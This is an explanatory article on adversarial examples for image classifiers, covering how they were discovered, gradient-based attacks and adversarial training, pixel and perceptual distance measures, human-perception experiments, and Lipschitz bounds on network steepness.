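# Adversarial Examples and the Smoothness of Neural Networks: Why Images That Look Alike Can Get Very Different Outputs

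## What adversarial examples are and how they were found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model's output becomes wrong, although people see no relevant change. The best-known cases are photographs. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, can label a photograph correctly and then label an altered copy "ostrich", even though a person comparing the two sees no difference. Two research groups found the effect independently in 2013. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judged them far less robust than human vision.

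These classifiers are neural networks, which are functions built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are mostly correct on a large set of labelled examples.

### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, has 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three values per pixel, so a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and a photograph of 224 by 224 has 150,528. If we treat these values as coordinates, every possible image of a given format is a point in a space with one dimension per value, called the input space. Nearly all points in this space are images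 that look like television static. The difference between a changed image and the original is called the perturbation, written δ, and is also a list with one number per coordinate.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual way a network labels an image. The network takes the image x and computes one number for each class, called the score or logit. A final function, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest of these numbers, which is also the class with the largest score because the softmax keeps the scores in order. The scores can take any value and shift as the pixels shift, but the label changes only when a different class gets the largest score.

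A label's decision region is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives that label. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest score. An image's margin is the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores, and changing the image's label requires closing that gap.

The gradient is the tool for closing this gap. The gradient of a score at an image lists how fast the score changes as each coordinate changes, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Programs compute it with backpropagation, as they do in training, but here they use it to change the pixels instead of the weights.

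Margin and gradient together give a first estimate of how far away the boundary is. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, work it out for a classifier with two classes that computes a single number Φ(x) and picks the label by its sign. As long as Φ changes at a constant rate along the way, the distance from x to the boundary is

|Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖,

the margin divided by the length of the gradient. If Φ is 3 at some image and its gradient has length 100, a step of length 0.03 in the right direction reaches the boundary. A small perturbation is therefore enough when the margin is thin or when the function is steep.

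The same book defines an adversarial example in a way that distinguishes it from an ordinary mistake. The definition uses a "ground-truth classifier", which stands in for how a person would label any image and has an extra label for nonsense. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies within a stated distance of x, the ground truth gives both the same meaningful label, and the network labels x correctly but x′ wrongly. The ground-truth condition excludes changes that really turn a 3 into a 7. It also requires correct labels for images that no camera would take, such as a photograph with a faint computed pattern on top. The training data cannot supply these labels, but people can label such a photograph without difficulty.

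### Two routes to the same finding

Researchers were fooling classifiers on purpose before 2013. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, tricked spam filters. Those filters were linear, meaning that they gave every word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could misspell the words that counted most heavily against a message, or add words that counted in its favour, and the message stayed readable. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist such attacks. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive attack they could think of got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. Biggio and Roli conclude that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one.

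A nonlinear classifier has a gradient at every point, which an attacker can use in place of the fixed weights of a linear classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented at a conference in 2013. They moved a malicious input in small steps against the gradient of the "malicious" score. Whenever the input went beyond a maximum distance from the original, they moved it back to the limit. In a demonstration on MNIST, a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, classified an altered 3 as a 7, although it looked only weakly like a 7. On PDF files, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack worked nearly as well when the group had no access to the detector's parameters and computed the gradients on a substitute trained on just 100 files.

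Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in these tests because the attack stalled. Far from the boundary, the networks' output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When the group added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate files, the search no longer stalled.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to find out what networks learn, with no attacker in mind. Half of their paper concerns the meaning of individual units inside a network. According to Biggio and Roli, the group looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label because it expected the change to be informative, such as a different background or a different shape for the object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible.

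### The smallest perturbation that works

Szegedy and colleagues posed the question as an optimisation problem. Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to an image x with m coordinates, and let l be a wrong label chosen in advance. The task is to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the perturbation. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is still an image. The problem is to find the closest image to x that the network labels l.

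In this form the problem is very hard to solve. The label jumps, so almost everywhere a tiny change in the pixels leaves f exactly as it was, and a search gets no hint about where to go. The authors therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They used the loss, a number that is small when the network assigns the label l a high probability and large when it does not, and which has a useful gradient. The new task was to

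minimise c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distance from the original image. A large c keeps the image close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label but moves the image further than necessary. They ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, with different values of c to look for the smallest perturbation that still produced the label l. For a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, this method would find the true minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so adversarial examples closer to the original than those in the paper may exist.

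The search found a close enough image for every network the group studied and every image it tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition in photograph recognition by a wide margin. Across 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value (the square root of the average squared change). That is less than two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The altered pictures printed in the paper, which the authors say they picked at random, all received the label "ostrich".

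On MNIST, the group compared adversarial perturbations with random ones. Each network misclassified every digit with an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 made for that network. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never lies in a direction that causes misclassification.

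Better accuracy on ordinary digits gave no protection either. An average distortion of 0.062 made a linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% get every training digit wrong. A network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.54% needed 0.065, even though it had made no errors on the undistorted training digits. Two other linear classifiers, trained with stronger limits on their weights, needed more distortion (0.1 and 0.14) but were less accurate, with test errors of 9.4% and 20%.

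### The same perturbation, another network

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such perturbations exploit accidents of a particular training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, then trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same layer sizes, while B's were different. They then made adversarial examples from test digits for one network and tested the other networks on them. The table gives the share of digits that each network got wrong.

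| Perturbation (distortion) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that works on A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for A, enlarged (0.1) | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged (0.1) | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged (0.1) | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations made for A transferred poorly to C, which was trained on different data. This is to be expected, because such a perturbation moves an image just past A's boundary, and C's boundary may lie in a slightly different place. When the group pushed further in the same direction, to a distortion of 0.1, C misclassified 43% of the digits. With random noise of the same size, C's error was 2.7%, barely above its 2.1% on unaltered digits. The two networks therefore shared many of the directions in which they were vulnerable, even though they had no training images in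 common.

More than half of the enlarged examples failed to fool C. Examples made for A fooled B, which had different layers but the same data, far more often than they fooled C, which had the same layers but different data. The experiment was also small, using three simple networks and images of handwritten digits. Still, adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others. Researchers call this transfer, and it has become one of the main facts that an explanation must account for. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still cites it as the reason to regard the vulnerability as a systematic property of deep learning rather than a fault of one implementation.

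### Faster searches, and training against them

The 2013 method needs a long optimisation for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. They set a limit ε on how much any coordinate may change and looked for the perturbation within that limit that most raises the loss for the correct label. If the loss changed at a constant rate along each coordinate, the best perturbation would shift every coordinate by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The method makes this shift, producing the image x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), which requires computing only one gradient. It is fast, but it does not guarantee that the label will change or that the result is the nearest adversarial example.

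A single step is limited because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead. After each step, they clipped any coordinate that had left the budget and recomputed the gradient, so the search could change direction as the loss changed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, called this search projected gradient descent and ran it from many random starting points within the budget. Iterated searches find subtler perturbations than a single step does, but they require one gradient computation per step.

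A fixed budget also lets researchers score a whole network. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed; the stalled searches of 2013 are an example. They report that a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255 per coordinate.

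Adversarial training uses the attacks to build a better network: one trains the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Szegedy and colleagues already tried a version on MNIST, with a pool of adversarial examples that they kept renewing, but their slow search made the idea impractical for larger work until the one-step method came along. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two layers,

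min over θ of the average, over images x, of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The inner part looks for the most damaging perturbation of each image, and this is the attack. The outer part chooses the weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. In ordinary training the inner part is missing, and the loss at x itself is all that matters.

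### Accurate and unstable at once

Szegedy and colleagues called the mapping from images to labels that networks learn "fairly discontinuous", and they analysed the stability of each layer to look for the cause. They were puzzled that the same networks generalise so well. Before their paper, deep learning researchers had debated how a network recognises an object from a new viewpoint, when the picture is far, pixel by pixel, from every training image. Those researchers took for granted that a network would handle images only slightly different from a training image. The experiments showed that networks failed on such images even though they could recognise objects from new viewpoints.

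A network can have high test accuracy and still have adversarial examples. Test accuracy is an average over images from the same source as the training data, while an adversarial search looks for the worst point in a small neighbourhood, and such a point would hardly ever turn up in a test set. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural images but fail on inputs that depart from them. The comparison describes the situation well, but it does not explain why a search finds a wrong answer beside practically every image it starts from when wrong answers are so rare that thousands of test images miss them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that rare pockets of error are scattered densely through the input space, but conceded that they had no deep understanding of how often such pockets occur.

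## What counts as close: pixel distances and human perception

The claim that almost every image is close to one the network gets wrong depends on how one measures the distance between images. Researchers mostly use two measures. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many others change. Some work also uses ℓ0, which counts the pixels that differ.

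### One perturbation, several sizes

A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by ε has an ℓ∞ size of ε and an ℓ2 length of ε√d. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness scale. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of an image by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74. Changing all 150,528 coordinates of a larger photograph by 4/255, half as much, gives an ℓ2 length of 0.0157 × 388, or about 6.1. It therefore makes sense to compare ℓ2 lengths only between images with the same number of coordinates.

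The two measures also allow different changes. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes three coordinates by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 length of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives about the same ℓ2 length, but in ℓ∞ the one-pixel change is the largest possible.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ in 2014 because digital cameras and image files round each pixel's brightness to fixed steps, which discards changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, since the number of changed pixels also matters for a human observer.

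A better argument for ℓ∞ starts from the budget's role as a labelling rule, under which every image within the budget of a 7 should also count as a 7. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) tested how well each distance supports this rule on MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He found a 7 and a 9 with an ℓ2 distance of only 3.21. Changing all 784 coordinates by 0.3, a common MNIST budget, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8.4, so an ℓ2 budget wide enough to cover noisy copies of a 7 would also include some 9s. In ℓ∞ the same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum, because at least one pixel is nearly black in one image and nearly white in the other.

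### Alike but far apart, different but close

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter concluded in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a small pixel distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

Two images can look alike without being close in ℓp distance, as small shifts show. Take a digit 1 drawn as a vertical white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the side turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white, a change with an ℓ2 length of √40, or about 6.3. Szegedy and colleagues fooled their MNIST networks with perturbations of length about 1.7. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 photographs, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly until a network labelled them "cat" and "truck". Each altered photograph was at least 0.87 from its original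 in ℓ∞ and at least 15.83 in ℓ2, about nine times the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255. Training a network to resist small ℓp perturbations therefore doesn't protect it against such shifts.

To test sufficiency, the group recruited 399 people online and had each label 25 images, choosing from ten labels. Some people saw unaltered images, others saw images altered to fool a network, and a third set saw images altered by a similar amount with the aim of misleading people as well. The table gives the share of correct answers.

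| Distance and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits, which a member of the team edited by hand. People read them as other digits with high confidence, 4.19 on a five-point scale. On the CIFAR-10 images that were meant to mislead, confidence fell to about 3, so many people were probably guessing at a spoiled picture. These images also used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller budgets might not allow enough change to fool people. Their experiment shows that two images can be close in norm and still look different to people, but it does not establish that this can happen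 at 8/255.

### Networks that ignore a real change

If a small edit can change which digit an image shows, a network that keeps its answer under every small edit will make mistakes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an image an invariance-based adversarial example when a perturbation within the allowed distance changes the label people give it but not the label the network gives it. In their opening example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a network with too much invariance still outputs "3".

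They argue that no budget avoids both kinds of error. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to an image x that would make people label it differently. Suppose the distance does not match human perception, so that some image with the same meaning as x lies further from x than ε*. A network that is robust only up to ε* may still misclassify that image, while one that is robust beyond ε* gives the old label to an image whose meaning has changed.

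A perfect distance would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Under a perfect distance, every cat image would be closer to all other cat images than to an image of anything else. One labelled image per class would then be enough to classify every other image, by giving each the label of the nearest labelled image.

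To produce such errors on MNIST, the group took a digit, searched the training set for the nearest digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the distance limit allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an ℓ0 limit, 55 of 100 attacks succeeded, and these changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. With an ℓ∞ limit, 21 of 100 succeeded at 0.3 and 37 of 100 at 0.4. One author, altering the digits by hand, changed the label of 88% of them at 0.4.

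Networks built to be robust did worse on these images than an ordinary one. On the successful examples at 0.4, the ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, and the robust networks did so between 8% and 27% of the time. The group also tested a network whose developers had proved that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change up to 0.4. This network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically made images but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it is wrong to assume that every image within 0.4 of a 3 is still a 3.

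Test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and in-between images rarely occur. A network can therefore rely on crude cues that hold up under large perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, though it has little to do with what makes an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

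Whether a perturbation can also change the true label of a photograph depends on the budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and perturbations of 32/255, computed with a robust network, that gradually turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Researchers commonly use budgets a quarter of those sizes, 4/255 and 8/255. At these smaller budgets, assuming that the label stays the same is much safer for photographs than for MNIST at 0.3 or 0.4.

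### Distances modelled on perception

Researchers have tried to build measures that match perception better than pixel distances do. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares statistics of small corresponding regions in two images, such as brightness and contrast. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for greater similarity. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, like pixel distances, can rate images that look alike as dissimilar and images that look different as similar. The horse and its slightly rotated copy score only 0.36. Pictures of two different animals score 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it score 0.77.

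LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) takes its distance from inside a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, feed both images to a network that has learned to classify photographs and record its activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a label. In each layer these numbers form a grid, with a list of values at every position. The method scales each list to length 1, takes the difference between the two images' lists, multiplies each entry by a weight and squares the length of the result. It then averages over the positions in a layer and adds up the layers:

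d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕ𝓌 − ŷ₀ₗₕ𝓌)‖₂².

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled lists for the two images, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l's grid, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the simplest version, all weights are 1. In other versions, the developers fit the weights to human judgments, which for one network means learning 1,472 weights.

For those judgments, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Across six test sets, ℓ2 matched 63.2% of the choices and SSIM matched 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Distances between the activations of three classification networks, with all activations weighted equally, matched 67.0% to 68.9%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly half of the gap between pixel distance and human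 consistency. Networks with random weights did little better than pixel distance, so the improvement comes from training and not just from the layered design.

LPIPS computes distance from the activations of a network that has adversarial examples. A perturbation that changes the network's label must change some of these activations, because the label depends on the image only through them. LPIPS is also differentiable, so the standard attacks apply to it directly.

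*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) tested whether small perturbations could flip a measure's ranking of two distorted images by their distance from the original. It used 12,227 sets of one original and two distorted versions, all chosen because every person had picked the same version as closer. The preferred version was then perturbed, by at most about 4/255 per coordinate, until the measure ranked it as the more distant one. Among the sets where the measure had first agreed with people, the ranking flipped in 24% for ℓ2, 54% for SSIM, and 78% or 88% for LPIPS, depending on the network behind it. LPIPS agrees best with people on ordinary distortions, but its rankings were much easier to flip than those of ℓ2. Another network-based measure, DISTS, flipped in only 21% of cases, so using a network in a distance does not have to make it this fragile. However,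 changing a single pixel flipped the DISTS ranking in 67% of cases. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the perturbations were imperceptible but did not collect new human judgments on the perturbed images.

The remedies come from work on robust classifiers. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies adversarial training to the image-processing part of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. The resulting distance outperforms R-LPIPS and, after further training on human judgments, comes close to the best non-robust measures. This fits the proof by Tramèr and colleagues, because getting a distance that holds up under attack first requires progress on the classification problem that the distance was supposed to help define.

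### Whether people can see the perturbations

Researchers usually judge whether a change to an image matters by its effect on people, and they often assume that adversarial perturbations have no such effect. This can mean that people cannot see the perturbation, that it does not bias their choices, or that it does not make them mistake one object for another, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

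Whether people can see a perturbation depends on its size and where it falls in the image. Some perturbations are so small that they are guaranteed to be invisible. In the best-known example, a panda that a network labels "gibbon", the change is less than one step of the 255-step brightness scale, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations imperceptible based on the pictures they printed. Larger perturbations can be noticeable. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note that an ℓ∞ limit does not stop people from noticing a change, and they describe their own perturbations as subtle, not invisible. A faint texture also shows more easily on a clear sky than on grass. "Imperceptible" is therefore a fair description of the smallest perturbations, but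 an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 does not guarantee that people won't see the change.

### Whether the perturbations bias people's choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make the perturbations as likely as possible to fool people. They computed each one against ten networks at once, because such perturbations transfer better. They also placed a layer in front of the networks that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Each coordinate could change by up to 32 brightness steps, enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). A rapid series of random patterns then cut off further processing, and the participants pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

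People might make more errors only because the perturbation spoils the picture. As a control, the group added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its overall statistics but breaks its fit with the image. The upright perturbations fooled two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, and the flipped ones less than 1.5% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright ones, though the difference was clear only for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and was borderline for spiders and snakes. In another test, neither of the available answers was right. People saw, for example, an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures.

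Veerabadran and colleagues' first experiment has the same design and the same number of people per pair of classes as the earlier one, so it is probably the same data rather than a replication. They estimate that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control (95% confidence interval).

Their later experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 steps of brightness. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants, who looked at two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. In the most informative experiment, the picture showed neither a cat nor a truck, for example, and the researchers perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. People leaned towards the version that the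 networks also scored higher for that class. Because their preference changed with the class they were asked about, a general preference for the cleaner or sharper image cannot explain the result.

The bias was small. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted version about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the experiment. With a perturbation of 2 steps, they chose it 52% of the time, still reliably above 50%. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Adversarial perturbations therefore do influence people's choices, but far less than they influence networks.

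Self-attention networks, a newer design, relate distant parts of an image to one another, while convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods. Perturbations made with self-attention networks influenced people more than those made with convolutional networks, and followed the edges in the picture more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks are both sensitive to fine statistical patterns in natural images, which complicates the view that networks rely on patterns people do not see.

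Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had reported a much closer match, but with a different task and mostly with more drastic images. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. In a later experiment, another 200 people saw handwritten digits that an attack had altered, in some cases across 14% of the pixels, and had to pick the digit the network had output, with the true digit excluded. Zhou and Firestone reported that 89% of them did better than chance.

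That figure counts everyone who scores even slightly above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people picked the network's digit on 16% of trials, where guessing would give 11%. They then reran the task with ten of the abstract patterns and four labels for each. Agreement with the network was 49.8% when the wrong labels were random, but fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, when the wrong labels shared obvious features with the pattern, such as "lighter" or "missile" for an orange curve that the network called "volcano". People were probably making educated guesses from colour and shape. The task also asked them to find a resemblance, so even strong agreement would not have shown that the images mislead people who look at them normally.

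### Whether the perturbations fool people

A person is fooled if they give the wrong label when the right one is available. Some people do this when they see an image briefly, but they rarely do when they have time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues found few errors when people simply classified a perturbed image, even at 16 steps of brightness. At 32 steps, 50 people with unlimited time confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was flipped. The group acknowledges that the perturbation may simply have hidden important parts of the animal. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people with enough time are not fooled by the perturbations that fool networks, and human vision remains the usual counterexample to the idea that such errors are inevitable.

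The claim is partly true by definition. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that a person gives without time pressure as the correct one. If a perturbation convinced even unhurried people that a cat was a dog, "dog" would be the correct label by this standard, and they would have made no error. To show that unhurried people can be fooled, researchers would need another way to determine the correct label.

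The comparison is also uneven in a way that favours people. An attack on a network follows that network's own gradient, but nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. The perturbations in these experiments were made using artificial networks and could affect people only by transfer. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the brain has feedback connections, which their networks lacked and which have little time to act when an image is shown briefly. These connections may make people more robust, or they may only make people different enough from the networks that the attacks fail to transfer. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment that came closer to a direct attack. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded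 as the network predicted, but the changes were easy to see. It is still an open question whether a subtle perturbation optimised against a person's brain would fool that person.

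## Whether a trained network is continuous, and how steep it is

Szegedy and colleagues called the mapping from images to labels discontinuous. The word fits in its everyday sense, because two images that look the same can get different labels. In mathematics, a function is continuous at a point if keeping the input close enough to that point keeps the output as close as desired to its value there. Whether a classifier meets this definition depends on whether we consider its labels or its scores.

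### Labels jump, scores do not

Suppose a classifier labels one photograph "cat" and another "dog", and we gradually fade the first into the second. Every blend along the way also gets a label. Since nothing lies between two labels on a finite list, the label must switch abruptly at least once. Any classifier that uses more than one label has such jumps, and so does a person who has to answer with one word. A jump is a problem only when it lies very close to a clear photograph.

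By contrast, a typical network's scores are continuous in its input. A typical layer computes Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and b is a list of constants. It then applies the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Both steps are continuous, and so is any chain of them.

Each ReLU in such a network either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, so each score changes at a constant rate in any given direction. The graph of a score therefore consists of flat facets, and the gradient changes only at the creases where facets meet. The creases take up no volume in the input space, so the scores are differentiable almost everywhere.

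"Discontinuous" in the 2013 paper can therefore only mean steep, in that the scores change a lot over a distance too small for people to notice.

### The Lipschitz constant

The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. If F(x) is the list of scores for an image x, it is the smallest number L for which

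‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of images x and x′. L also equals the greatest local steepness anywhere, where local steepness means the fastest rate at which F changes in any direction at a given point. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no known algorithm does it in a time that stays practical as networks grow.

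An easy upper bound on L is the product of the layers' largest singular values. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so multiplying two inputs by a layer's matrix increases the distance between them by at most that factor. Adding b shifts both equally, and the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The next layer can stretch the difference again, so the factors multiply.

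For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed values of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. The product is about 790,000. It leaves out the contrast-normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their overall size and contribute factors that depend on a constant in their formula.

The product rule does not cover designs such as self-attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another. The steepness of such a layer grows without limit as the input grows, so it is not Lipschitz, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. The layer is still continuous, and its steepness on actual images is finite because pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

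### What a margin guarantees

With a known L, the margin gives a guarantee. Suppose a network gives an image the label y, and let j be any other class. A perturbation of length r moves the list of scores by at most L·r. The gap between the scores of y and j shrinks fastest when the first falls and the second rises by the same amount. In that case each of them changes by at most L·r/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·r. The label cannot change until some gap reaches zero, and so no perturbation shorter than

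margin / (√2 · L)

changes it. This resembles the earlier estimate of the distance to the boundary, the margin divided by the length of the gradient. The difference is that L covers the steepest point anywhere, not just the steepness at the image, which makes the result a guarantee. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that the label is right.

For AlexNet, a margin of 10 and an L of 790,000 give a distance of about 0.000009. Changing a single colour value by one brightness step moves the image by 0.004, so the guarantee covers no other image that an ordinary file can store. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet had an ℓ2 length of roughly 2.5, nearly 300,000 times the guaranteed distance. The boundary could lie almost anywhere between the two distances, so the bound does not show whether AlexNet is fragile or safe. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply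 that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out.

L also matters only relative to the margin, as a ratio, because multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies both L and every margin by 100 without changing any label.

### How steep trained networks are

The product is a loose bound because it assumes that each layer most stretches the direction the previous layer stretched most. In practice these directions rarely line up. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case where the directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction. Each ReLU step then lowers the constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. A network with five layers of weights has four such steps, so its constant is nearly 100 times smaller than the product.

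They used this idea to compute a tighter upper bound. They also searched for steep points, which gives a lower bound because L is at least as large as the steepness at any point. The table shows their results for convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

| Layers | Product of the layers | Tighter upper bound | Steepest point found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
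| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

The upper bounds grow rapidly with depth, while the steepest slopes found grow only a little. The true values are probably much closer to the slopes found. Scaman and Virmaux also trained networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid can cover the whole input space. For one with ten layers, the grid gave a maximum slope of 17.1, while the tighter upper bound was 2,463. The search used for the last column of the table found a maximum of only 5.8 for the same network, so it missed steeper points, but it was off by a much smaller factor than the upper bound.

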